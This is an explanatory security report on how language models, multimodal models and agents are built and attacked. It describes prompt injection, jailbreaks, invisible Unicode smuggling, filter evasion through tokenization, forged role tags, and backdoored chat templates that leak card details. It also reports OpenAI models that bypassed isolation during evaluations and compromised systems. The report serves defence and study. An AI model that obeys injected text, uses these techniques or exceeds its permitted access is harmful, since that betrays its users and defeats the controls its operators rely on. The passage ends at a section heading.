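# How language models, multimodal models and AI agents are built, and what each design means for security

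## The parts of the three systems and the terms of security analysis

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with some software around them. Multimodal models also accept images, sound or video. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with ordinary software turning its output into actions such as opening a file or sending an email. Security analysts want to know where an attacker could get something in or out of these systems, what damage would follow, and which component could prevent it. Much of this depends on how engineers put the system together.

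### One sentence through a language model

Nearly every current language model descends from the transformer, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Engineers have since replaced many details, but Raschka notes in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* how similar in structure the models of 2024 and 2025 still are to OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019. Most of the numbers below describe Solar Open 2, a Korean model from July 2026, and come from Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).

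Suppose somebody types "Forward the invoice to Dana." The tokenizer, a small separate program, splits the sentence into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each with its number in that vocabulary. "Forward" might be one token and "Dana" two, because common strings have their own tokens and the tokenizer splits rare ones into several. Solar Open 2's vocabulary has 196,608 tokens.

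Each token's number selects a row from a table of learned values. The row is the token's embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers, and the whole table holds about 805 million numbers. The row for "invoice" is the same whether the word came from a mailbox's owner or from a stranger who wrote to them.

At this point each vector describes one token in isolation. Attention is the step that brings in information from the rest of the text:

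$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V$$

The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The matrices Q, K and V hold these vectors for all tokens, one row per token. The product $QK^{\top}$ is a square table of scores, where the entry in row t and column s measures the match between the query of token t and the key of token s. The number $d_k$ is the length of a query or key, which is 128 in Solar Open 2. Longer vectors give larger scores, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that very large scores would put almost all the weight on a single token early in training. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ prevents that. The mask M adds zero to the score if token s is at or before token t and minus infinity if it comes later, so that no token draws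 on text that follows it. Softmax then turns each row of scores into nonnegative weights that sum to one, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying by V gives each token a weighted average of its own value and the values of the tokens before it.

The attention formula has no term for who wrote a token. The mask blocks tokens based only on their position, and the scores are computed from the vectors. If the context (everything the model reads when it produces its next token) contains both a stranger's letter and the owner's request, both enter the same averages. Developers mark the source of a passage with role tags, but the model processes these tags as tokens with embeddings, like the rest of the text.

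The model runs attention many times in parallel, each time with different matrices. Each of these parallel runs is called a head, and Solar Open 2 has 64 heads, compared with 8 in the original transformer. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. In Solar Open 2, this network is a mixture of experts. A small router sends each token through 8 of 320 sub-networks, and one further sub-network processes every token, so each token uses only 15 billion of the model's 250 billion weights. Attention and the feed-forward network together form a layer, and Solar Open 2 has 48 layers in sequence. The Chinese company Moonshot lists larger figures in its model card, *Kimi K3*: 93 layers, vectors of 7,168 numbers, and 16 of 896 experts per token.

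Only 12 of Solar Open 2's 48 layers use the full attention formula. The other 36 use linear attention, which compresses everything read so far into a fixed-size state and so needs far less memory on long texts. The linear layers also carry the word order. Kimi K3 uses full attention in 24 of its 93 layers, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the median share of full-attention layers is a quarter across the seven 2026 models it covers. Both kinds of layer mix the owner's text with strangers' text.

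After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by another matrix to get a score for each of the 196,608 vocabulary entries, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the whole computation again. Because the model's output becomes part of its input, an early error can influence everything after it. The random draw also means that the same attack text can fail on one run and succeed on the next, so researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

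### What encoders and harnesses add

A multimodal model puts an encoder in front of a language model. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Google's Gemma 3. An image of 896 by 896 pixels is divided into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, and an encoder with about 417 million weights turns these 4,096 patches into vectors. Averaging neighbouring vectors reduces their number to 256, and a matrix then gives each the same length as a word's embedding. The resulting vectors are placed in the context alongside the word embeddings. The language model itself can stay unchanged. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes connecting a finished image encoder to a finished text-only model by training only a small network between them. Audio encoders similarly turn short slices of a recording into vectors. Vectors produced from pixels, unlike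 those from typed text, can differ from every row of the embedding table, which gives an attacker a wider range of possible inputs to the language model.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool is a program with defined arguments, such as a calendar query. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, collects the standing instructions, tool descriptions, any relevant notes from earlier sessions and the user's request, and passes them to the model as context. If the model outputs a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. It stops when the task is complete or it reaches a step limit. The notes serve as the agent's memory because the model's weights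 do not change during use. Anything the agent should retain has to go into a file and back into the context later.

The model in such a system only produces text, and the harness carries out the actions. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, count tools, memory, permissions and five other functions as parts of the harness, but exclude the model's weights and the environment the agent works on. They cite a test of coding agents in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 2% of the tasks in one harness and 12% in another. Security measurements are just as hard to transfer between harnesses, because a good part of the attack surface is in the harness.

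### The mail assistant

This report uses one invented example throughout. A person, the owner, has an assistant that reads their mail and attached images, searches their files, and can send mail in their name. The model runs on a provider's server, which also handles requests from other customers. The harness runs on the owner's computer and stores the mailbox password. Agents already in wide use can do more. For example, OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, also runs shell commands and installs extensions written by third parties.

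When the owner types "Forward the invoice to Dana", the model emits a search call. The harness searches the mailbox and returns a plumber's message containing a photographed invoice. The message text and photograph enter the context, the model emits a call to send mail, and the harness sends the mail. The plumber therefore wrote part of the context the model read before choosing a recipient.

### The terms

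The attack surface of a system is every point where an attacker can put something in or get something out. For the mail assistant, it includes every incoming message, every image, the shared files, the tools and the provider's server. It also includes the send function, because stolen data can leave through it.

A trust boundary is a line where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one, such as when the plumber's message enters the context.

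Privilege is the set of actions a party or component has permission to perform. The plumber has the privilege of delivering a message to the mailbox, while the assistant has all of the owner's privileges over it. A security problem arises when text from a party with little privilege steers a component with a lot. Gertler and colleagues mention a reported case in the code editor Cursor, which was connected to a Supabase database. The agent treated text from users like commands from a trusted source, so a user's words could trigger database operations that only the agent had permission to run.

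A point of control is a place where software or a person can check or enforce a rule. The harness has one at every tool call, where it can compare the recipient of an email with the owner's address book. A sandbox limits what a process can reach, while permissions determine which of the reachable actions the agent may take without asking. Gertler and colleagues point out that either can fail while the other still works: an agent inside an intact sandbox can still delete the files it has there, and no approval rule contains a process that has escaped. A line in the standing instructions such as "never send mail to strangers" differs from both because, as Pirch and colleagues note, such guidance works only through the model, and later text in the context can override it.

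Security engineers have three long-established terms for the damage itself. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to some information can obtain it. Integrity means that data and actions remain as the entitled person intended. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. The mail assistant loses confidentiality if it sends a bank statement to a stranger, integrity if it changes the account number on an invoice, and availability if a flood of messages keeps it busy all day. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) treats integrity as the main target throughout an agent, because harm takes the form of actions the user did not intend. In the mail assistant, one loss often leads to another. For example, sending an email the owner never asked for is a loss of integrity, and that email can disclose the bank statement.

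### Attacks, accidents and two kinds of hostile text

The assistant might also send the invoice to the wrong Dana because the address book has two. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between threats that arise from flaws inside the agent and threats that outside adversaries initiate. Both can cause the same damage, but testing is a better guide to the first kind. A failure rate on ordinary mail predicts future failures on ordinary mail, whereas an attacker looks for the inputs that work and repeats them. If a hostile message succeeds one time in a thousand and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of a thousand messages succeeds is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

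Failures can be serious even without an attacker. During internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and of other organisations' systems. Gertler and colleagues mention no outside attacker in their account. In a preliminary test that OpenAI built afterwards, a production harness and system prompt (the developer's or operator's standing instructions) reduced the tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems by more than a hundredfold in some cases. This is one developer's result on one test, but the effect is large and came from changes outside the weights.

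Prompt injection and jailbreaks are two kinds of hostile input. Prompt injection is text from a less trusted source that makes a model act against the instructions of a more trusted one. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email that tells an assistant to forward the user's tax return. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker rather than the victim, and gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The terms overlap when a user persuades a model to ignore the system prompt of the company that deployed it, which many people call direct injection.

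Xu and colleagues trace both prompt injection and jailbreaks to the same main cause, a failure to separate instructions from data. This explains injection well but jailbreaks less well. The user is entitled to give instructions, so a model that separated them from data perfectly would still have to recognise which ones to refuse.

### Where an attacker can stand

The user can type or upload anything, see the answers and try again. On a hosted service, the user cannot edit the system prompt or the harness. Users have little reason to steal data from their own mailboxes, so an attack by a user mainly threatens the developer's rules or, when a company provides the assistant to its staff, the company's files.

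An attacker who writes content that the model reads needs no account, only the owner's email address. This attacker can act through messages, images, shared files and web pages, and normally sees no output unless the assistant sends some. Chu ranks this source lowest in trust but observes that most agents treat its content as highly trustworthy. Pirch and colleagues also assume that this attacker fully knows an open-source agent's code and default settings, which is realistic because anyone can download them.

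Another customer on the same server cannot directly access the mailbox or the owner's context. However, they share hardware and perhaps stored intermediate results with the owner, and they can send requests and measure how long the answers take. The danger is mostly to confidentiality.

A supplier of data or software can plant an attack before the assistant starts work. Training data, model weights, tools and skills (packaged instructions, sometimes with code) may all contain hostile content that can stay inactive for months. In February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills for OpenClaw-style agents. According to *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), skills and plugins in current designs of this type receive the agent's full privilege as soon as they load.

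A holder of the weights has a copy of the model, either stolen or published by the developer. Kimi (2026) announced the release of all 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3, so anyone with enough hardware can hold this position for that model. The holder can run the copy without the provider's filters, retrain it, and compute exactly how each change to the input affects the output. Holding the weights does not give access to the owner's mailbox, but an attacker can combine positions. For example, a stranger who holds the weights can test a hostile email on their own copy before sending it.

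Chu's survey lists six classes of actor. It has no separate row for the other customer or the holder of the weights, though it counts access to weights as a kind of knowledge. It adds the developer, the company that operates the system, and peer agents. For the mail assistant, a peer agent is another author of content. A dishonest developer or operator is a different problem because that party runs the points of control.

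### The mail assistant's trust boundaries

| Crossing | Less trusted side | More trusted side | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, images and files enter the context | Their authors | The owner's session | The harness filters or labels content before the model reads it |
| The owner's request enters the context | The owner as user | The developer and operator, whose rules apply | Training to refuse; filters on input and output |
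| A tool call leaves the model | The model, after everything it has read | The harness, with the owner's password | The harness checks recipient, attachment and file path |
| Requests meet on the provider's server | Other customers | The owner's data there | The provider keeps customers' stored results apart |
| A tool, skill or set of weights arrives | Its supplier | The owner's computer and the model's behaviour | Signatures, review, narrow permissions |

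The table has no row for a boundary inside the context because ordinary software enforces none there. The system prompt, the request and the plumber's email form a single sequence. Pirch and colleagues examined OpenClaw and three similar agents and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data in a shared context. The harness can intervene before the email enters that sequence or after the model produces a tool call. Pirch and colleagues emphasize the tool call because they regard the model as an untrusted component. They argue that a model that reliably resists manipulation is not feasible in the foreseeable future.

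## Tokenizers and chat templates

The plumber's email reaches the model as a list of token numbers. A chat template marks where each message begins and who sent it, and the tokenizer converts the resulting text into that list. Openly published models come with both as files alongside the weights, so an attacker can manipulate either the text that passes through them or the files themselves.

### Cutting a word into tokens

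Most language models use a vocabulary built by byte-pair encoding. A program splits a large sample of text into single letters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often, and joins it into a new vocabulary entry. It then counts again, treating the new entry as one unit, and continues until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. The result is a list of merges in the order the program found them.

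Suppose the list has six merges: e+r, e+n, a+s, en+d, s+end and send+er. To encode the word "sender", the tokenizer starts with the letters and applies the merges in order:

s e n d e r → s e n d er → s en d er → s end er → send er → sender

The merge a+s does not apply here. But in the misspelling "asender", it joins the s to the a before s+end can apply, so the extra letter at the front changes every token in the word, which becomes the three tokens "as", "end" and "er".

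The smaller pieces stay in the vocabulary, so "sender" can also be written as "send" plus "er" or as six separate letters. This tiny vocabulary allows nine ways to cut the word. The tokenizer always picks the same one, but a model can usually read the others. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its performance on randomly cut text. It also cites an attack that gets past a model's safety training by cutting an unchanged string in unusual ways. The attack requires control over the token numbers, which someone who holds the weights has but someone who only sends an email doesn't.

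Real tokenizers usually start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, rather than from letters. The vocabulary has an entry for each of the 256 possible bytes, so the tokenizer can encode any character, however rare.

### Special tokens and the chat template

A special token is a vocabulary entry that developers reserve for marking structure, such as the start of a message. Ordinary text should never produce it. The chat template is a short program that takes a list of messages, each with a role and some text, and writes them out as one sequence with these markers in place. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, reproduce the markers of Meta's Llama 3.1. In that format, the owner's request becomes the following sequence, read from top to bottom:

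| Piece of the sequence | Kind of token | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens a role label | Reserved | Template |
| user | Ordinary | Template |
| Marker that closes a role label | Reserved | Template |
| Forward the invoice to Dana. | Ordinary | Owner |
| Marker that ends a message | Reserved | Template |
| Marker that opens a role label | Reserved | Template |
| assistant | Ordinary | Template |
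| Marker that closes a role label | Reserved | Template |

The model continues from the last row, so its next tokens form a reply. The role tag consists of the three kinds of marker and the role name. The role name is an ordinary word, and only the reserved tokens around it distinguish it from the same word in an email.

### A filter that reads different pieces

Companies often put a filter in front of a model, typically a much smaller classifier that labels each message harmless or hostile. The filter has its own tokenizer. *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) showed that small changes to a few key words can reverse the filter's label while the model behind it still interprets the message correctly.

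*Tokenization Attacks on LLMs* (Yeung, 2026) gives an example with WordPiece, which splits a word by taking the longest vocabulary entry that matches its start, then repeating this on the remainder. The word "instructions" is a single token. In "finstructions", the longest match is "fins", and the remainder splits into "truct" and "ions". A classifier that learned to associate the token "instructions" with prompt injection no longer receives it. The larger model that the classifier protects has usually been trained on enough misspelt text to recover the meaning.

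Giving the filter the same tokenizer as the model would not solve this, because a small classifier can still misclassify text containing pieces that were absent from its training data. *TokenBreak* proposes a fix based on Unigram, a method that compares different ways of splitting the whole text and picks the most probable. A familiar word then tends to stay intact when a stray letter is added next to it. Software can run a Unigram tokenizer first and translate its pieces into the filter's own tokens, so the filter needs no retraining. This helps less when the change is inside the word. *Emoji Attack* (2024) misled several language models used as safety judges, including Llama Guard, by inserting characters in the middle of words.

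### Characters that people cannot see

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes a block of invisible "tag" characters. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* says they were originally meant to indicate the language of a text. The block has a tag character for each printable English character, and *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) notes that almost no font displays them. A stranger can write a sentence in tag characters at the end of an email, and the recipient will see a blank space or nothing.

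The model can read such a sentence because the tokenizer falls back on bytes. Yeung shows that DeepSeek's tokenizer turns each tag character into three or four tokens. The first two are always the same and the rest depend on the hidden letter, so the encoding amounts to a simple substitution cipher.

A model that can read invisible text will not necessarily act on it. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested five models on trivia questions that contained an invisible instruction to give a different answer. Half the tests used tag characters, and half spelled the instruction in binary with two kinds of zero-width character. Across the 8,308 outputs, access to a Python tool had the largest effect on how often models followed the instruction, because they could write code to decode it. With the tool, the rate rose from 16.9% to 71.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.1% to 20.6% for GPT-5.2.

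Most of those successes came when the system prompt included a hint that hidden characters were present or an explanation of how to decode them. When there was no hint, the success rates were at most 1.1% without tools and 11% with them. An attacker who can only send email would face these lower rates, but could send many emails. An attacker who also supplies a tool description could provide the hint.

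The fix is to delete the tag characters before tokenization. Software has to do this explicitly because NFKC, a standard procedure for replacing variant characters with common ones, leaves them in place, according to trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter*. In some programming environments one pass is not enough, because deleting one tag character can join the two halves of another. A filter also can't simply delete every invisible character because, as Graves notes, several Indian scripts and many emoji depend on zero-width joiners.

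Deleting the characters on a list removes all of them but leaves any others in place. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) built invisible jailbreaks from 256 variation selectors, which are characters that normally adjust the appearance of the character before them. A defence against tag characters alone would miss these jailbreaks.

### Vocabulary entries that training hardly touched

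Developers build the tokenizer separately from the model, often using a different sample of text. A string can be common enough in the tokenizer's sample to get its own token but almost never appear in the model's training text. The model learns little about such a token, so the token's embedding carries no useful meaning. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents automated ways to find these "glitch tokens" and describes the hallucinations and garbled output they can cause. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) analyses 7,895 of them.

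This failure can happen without an attacker, since a customer whose product code happens to be a glitch token may get nonsense back. Glitch tokens are now much less useful for attacks. Yeung recalls cases in which they made older models reveal their system instructions, but judges their impact on current models to be often minimal. Their remaining uses are narrower, such as getting a particular string past a blocklist. Developers can remove glitch tokens from the vocabulary before training. For a model that is already trained, *GlitchPatch* (2026) replaces the faulty token with other tokens that spell the same text, which is possible because every string can be split into tokens in several ways.

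### Forged role tags

Tokenizers commonly look for marker strings before they apply merges. If the plumber's email contains a marker's characters, a server without safeguards converts them into the same reserved token that the template uses. The model then receives a message boundary identical to a genuine one, and the plumber can follow it with a message that appears to come from the owner. Yang and colleagues tested 256 tokenizers from popular open models and could forge a boundary this way with every one.

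Developers usually rely on an option in the tokenizer library of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The option encodes marker strings as ordinary text, but only if the model's files declare those markers as special tokens. Many files register the markers around tool calls, tool results and written reasoning as ordinary added tokens, so the option misses them. With the option on, 56.6% of the 256 tokenizers remained open to forgery. The share was 84.7% among Qwen models and zero among those from Meta, Google and OpenAI. This gap matters most for agents, because the unprotected markers include those around tool results, which may contain a stranger's email.

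Zhan and colleagues measured how much more effective a forged tag is when its markers are encoded as reserved tokens. They placed a forged system message in a tool result and encoded the same text in two ways, with the markers either as reserved tokens or as ordinary tokens. Ordinary tokens make the sequence longer, so a control version kept the reserved tokens and split other words to match that length. On Llama 3.1, the agent called the attacker's harmful tool in 97.8% of control cases and 39.7% of cases with ordinary tokens. In three of the four model families, the difference was between 39 and 66 percentage points.

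Qwen3-8B was the exception, with a difference of 8 points or less. Suppressing the model's written reasoning increased the difference to 50 points in the harmful-tool test. Qwen apparently used that reasoning to infer from the text alone that a new message had begun, and acted on that.

An attacker can also look for substitutes for the marker. On Llama 3.1, replacing the marker's embedding with that of the nearest ordinary token fully restored the attack. Zhan and colleagues then searched more than a hundred alternative spellings per model. With the best spellings, the attack's success rate came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of its rate without any defence, so the defence offers much less protection against an attacker who adapts to it.

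Deleting marker strings from messages blocks the direct forgery, but it damages legitimate text. A programmer may well ask the mail assistant about a log file that contains them. Yang and colleagues instead use two encoders. The template layer writes reserved tokens directly as numbers, while message text goes through a copy of the tokenizer that has lost the table linking marker strings to those numbers. If $C$ is the set of reserved tokens and $E(t)$ the set of tokens that this copy produces from a text $t$, then

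$$E(t)\cap C=\varnothing \quad\text{for every } t.$$

The method needs no list of forbidden strings, and every character still reaches the model. On 200 questions about text containing markers, accuracy was 59.9% with this method, 8.5% with standard tokenization and 2.2% when the markers were deleted. Ordinary prompts produced the same tokens as before. The method has to run where tokenization happens, which for the mail assistant is the provider's server.

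### Template files as code

The preceding defence assumes that the template can be trusted. Many open models come as GGUF files, which pack the weights, the vocabulary and the template together. The template is a program in Jinja2, a web templating language with conditions, loops and text operations. Volunteers produce many of these files by compressing a developer's original model, so several people may have had the chance to alter the template.

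A malicious template can try to break out of Jinja2 and run other code on the server. In April 2026 CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, warned that SGLang, a popular program for serving models, allowed this. The attacker's Python code ran once the server had loaded a malicious model file and received one request to a particular function. The Hacker News (2026) links the case to similar flaws in llama-cpp-python in 2024 and vLLM in 2025. The remedy is to run templates in a sandbox that blocks access to the rest of Python. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only SGLang versions before 0.5.11 as affected.

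A sandbox doesn't stop a template from adding a sentence to the prompt, because templates normally add text. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added fewer than ten lines to existing templates. The new lines inserted a hidden system instruction when the user's message contained a chosen everyday phrase, and otherwise left the template's output unchanged. Across 18 models, an instruction to answer with plausible errors cut average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%. Using the phrase with the original template, or the altered template without the phrase, changed accuracy by about two points on average.

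The same method worked on a shopping agent. In all four trials, the template made the agent send the card details to the researchers' server, but only once a payment form appeared, and the purchase still went through normally. Hugging Face's security scans did not flag the altered files the team uploaded. *BadTemplate* (2026), from another team, describes a similar backdoor that also needs no retraining.

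There is little sign so far that criminals use malicious chat templates. Hodgkinson, in *Trust at Inference Time*, scanned the GGUF files on Hugging Face for the software company Splunk, using data from January 2026. After removing duplicates from about 156,000 entries, he had roughly 50 templates worth inspecting and found none malicious. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates on the site in April, so his result is reassuring but may be incomplete.

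The vocabulary file deserves the same suspicion. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, Divyanshu (2026) changed the text attached to a single token, so that when the model produced the command to list files, the tokenizer wrote out a command to delete one. The attack did not change the weights, and later fine-tuning would not repair the file. A harness that checks tool calls after decoding would at least be checking the altered command.

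Comparing a template with the developer's original is easy and reveals added lines, though Fogel and colleagues warn that many companies make legitimate changes of their own. Scanners can look for suspicious patterns, but an attacker can disguise them. A digital signature over the whole package would prove that nobody had altered it since the signer released it, but someone would still have to read the template to check that it is harmless.

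### What escaping can guarantee

With untampered files and separate encoders, no text in an email can become a reserved token, which is a stronger guarantee than anyone can give about a model's behaviour. Its practical value varies. In Yang and colleagues' tests with a bare task instruction, forged user messages succeeded 99.9% of the time with standard tokenization and 92.8% when their text could not produce reserved tokens. When the system prompt also told the model to treat the message as data, the same change cut success from 98.3% to 50.0% on Llama 3.1 and from 99.0% to 23.3% on Ministral 3. The average success rate of forged system messages rose from 46.9% to 68.0%, because the marker text now stayed inside the user's own message, where models were more likely to comply.

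Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, tested current commercial models with ordinary text that imitated role tags, combined with requests phrased like a user's. In their own set of agent tasks, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it succeeded 72.5% of the time. A very small transformer could identify the true sender by looking back to the last reserved token. But in ordinary training conversations, a message's style and the look of the text around it also identify the sender, so this training doesn't force a model to rely on the reserved token, the only sign an attacker cannot forge.

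## Whether a model can keep instructions apart from data

Separate encoders can stop a stranger from forging a role tag, but they don't determine what the model does with the text between genuine tags. The owner wants the model to carry out their request and to use the plumber's email only as material for that request. Researchers call this instruction-data separation, and some older kinds of software have it.

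### Databases, memory and prompts

Suppose the harness keeps the mail in a database and looks up messages by sender. If a programmer builds the lookup by pasting the sender's name into a command, someone can choose a name that contains database commands, and the database will run them. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language most databases use. A parameterised query prevents it by sending the command with an empty slot for the name, so the command does the same thing whatever the slot contains. The database only compares the name with the stored names, even if the name contains commands.

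Computer memory has a similar protection. Attackers who wrote data into a running program's memory could once get the processor to run that data as code. Operating systems now mark regions of memory as non-executable, and the processor does not run anything stored there.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but David C argues that the comparison is dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A database already handles commands and data differently, so engineers only have to enforce that difference. A language model uses all text in the same way, to predict the next token. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV and the CV contains a hidden request for approval, the model bases its prediction on both requests. Training the model to prefer instructions, or highlighting the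 data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges can trick into misusing its access.

His description fits the attention formula, which has no term for a text's author. But a prediction can depend on anything in the context, including a role tag, so a next-token predictor could in principle learn to obey only the owner. How far models have learned this has to be measured.

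### Measuring separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, treat a model as a function $g$ with two inputs, an instruction $s$ and some data $d$. They add a short extra request $x$, the probe, to one input or the other and compare the results:

$$\mathrm{sep}(g)=\mathbb{E}\;\mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\;g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ measures how much the two output distributions differ, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many tasks. A model that simply joined its two inputs would score zero.

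Nobody can compute this over every possible output, so the team wrote probes whose answers contain a word that is unlikely to appear otherwise. In one test, the instruction asks for the sentiment of a comment about a product launch, and the probe asks for the name for a group of crows. The word "murder" is unlikely to appear in the output unless the model answered the probe. Of the probes that a model answers when they are in the instruction, the practical separation score is the share it does not answer when they are in the data. If a model answers 90 of 100 probes in the instruction, and 63 of those 90 in the data as well, its separation score is 27/90, or 30%. Its utility score, the share of all probes it answers in the instruction, is 90%.

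On the 9,160 items of the resulting SEP benchmark, GPT-4 scored 20.8% in 2024, and 95.3% with a prompt that told it which part to treat as data. The team warns that GPT-4 helped generate the benchmark. Fine-tuning raised the average score of seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but their utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. Newer models don't necessarily do better without such measures. *Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) reports 24.3% for Qwen3.5-9B, after correcting a fault in the benchmark's grader, which had counted short answers when they appeared inside unrelated words.

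SEP's probes are harmless questions that nobody has tuned to a particular model. A low score suggests that the model has trouble keeping instructions apart from data, but a high score shows only that it usually ignores questions like these.

### An argument that no model can guarantee it

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, set out to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in models of the usual design. The property they examine is Semantic-Faithful Control. It covers the model's decisions about refusing, using tools, routing requests and writing to memory. Let $s$ be the trusted instructions and let $u$ and $u'$ be two untrusted texts with the same meaning. The property requires that

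$$u\equiv_{\mathrm{sem}}u'\;\Rightarrow\;\Pi_{\mathrm{ctrl}}Y(s\Vert u)=\Pi_{\mathrm{ctrl}}Y(s\Vert u'),$$

where $Y$ is the model's distribution over actions and $\Pi_{\mathrm{ctrl}}$ picks out the decisions just listed. If an email asks for a bank statement, the model's decision about the mail tool must be the same whether the request is in plain English, in an encoded form, or followed by a meaningless string of characters.

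System prompts and user messages share one embedding table, so a word has the same vector whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues compared published system prompts with 50,000 user messages using three tokenizers. They found that between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also occurred in the user messages.

Next comes the error in recovering a text's source. Suppose that trusted and untrusted text are equally common and that a classifier sees only the model's internal vector $Z$ for a token. Even the best possible classifier then makes errors at the rate

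$$P_e^{*}=\tfrac12\Big(1-\mathrm{TV}\big(P_{Z\mid \mathrm{trusted}},\,P_{Z\mid \mathrm{untrusted}}\big)\Big).$$

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For example, if trusted text produces vectors in region A 80% of the time and in region B 20% of the time, while untrusted text produces vectors in region C 80% of the time and in B 20%, TV is 0.8. The classifier is always right in A and C but can only guess in B, so it is wrong in half of the 20% of cases that fall in B, which gives the same 10% error rate as the formula.

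Attention then carries untrusted text into the decision. At the position where the model is about to act, it forms the sum

$$\sum_{j\in T}\alpha_j v_j+\sum_{j\in U}\alpha_j v_j,$$

where $T$ and $U$ are the trusted and untrusted tokens, $\alpha_j$ the attention weights and $v_j$ the value vectors. Setting every weight in the second sum to zero would keep the stranger out, but the assistant could no longer read the email.

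The remaining option is to train the model to ignore differences in wording. Training can cover only a finite number of the unlimited ways to reword a text, and good behaviour on those doesn't establish good behaviour on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing operating inside the shared computation can guarantee the property. They exempt systems that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, block attention between them, or leave the decision to software outside the model.

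### What the argument leaves open

Instructions and data do overlap in their embeddings, but the model decides from later vectors, which already include information from the surrounding text. Pant and colleagues assume that these later vectors overlap too, reasoning that a model otherwise couldn't process user text in the same space as instructions. But two sets of vectors can differ reliably in one direction and share all the others. The small transformer that Edelman and colleagues described shows that shared embeddings don't force an overlap, because it identifies the sender by looking back to the last reserved token. Pant and colleagues dismiss such tokens because an attacker can type them, but separate encoders prevent that.

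They also measured a statistic for the distance between the vectors of system prompts and user messages in Llama 3.1 8B. It rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 in layer 8, then fell to 0.76 in layer 31. These values don't settle whether the model keeps the two apart, because groups that lie close together can have a moderate distance without overlapping at all.

The step about training also has a gap. Finite examples can't certify a model's behaviour on a new wording, but this doesn't imply, as the proof requires, that the behaviour fails there. A model whose weights make it refuse every tool call treats all wordings alike, though it would be a poor assistant. The argument supports the narrower conclusion that training and testing on examples can't by themselves guarantee how a model will behave on new wordings.

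Semantic-Faithful Control concerns whether a model behaves consistently across wordings, whereas prompt injection concerns whose wishes the model carries out. Even a complete proof about consistency would therefore not cover the property the owner needs. A model that obeys every stranger, however they phrase their request, satisfies Semantic-Faithful Control perfectly. A model that never obeys strangers might still violate it, for instance by filing an invoice in plain text but not the same invoice in an encoding it can't read.

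The absence of a guarantee also does not imply frequent failure, and the theorem does not help estimate how often attacks succeed. If TV were 0.9998, the classifier would be wrong once in ten thousand cases. When Pant and colleagues tried five injection techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, both models refused all five. The attacks changed the length and tone of the replies, which Pant and colleagues concede does not strictly violate the property. As examples of real violations, they cite published strings of near-meaningless characters that turn refusals into compliance.

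### Text that sounds like another role

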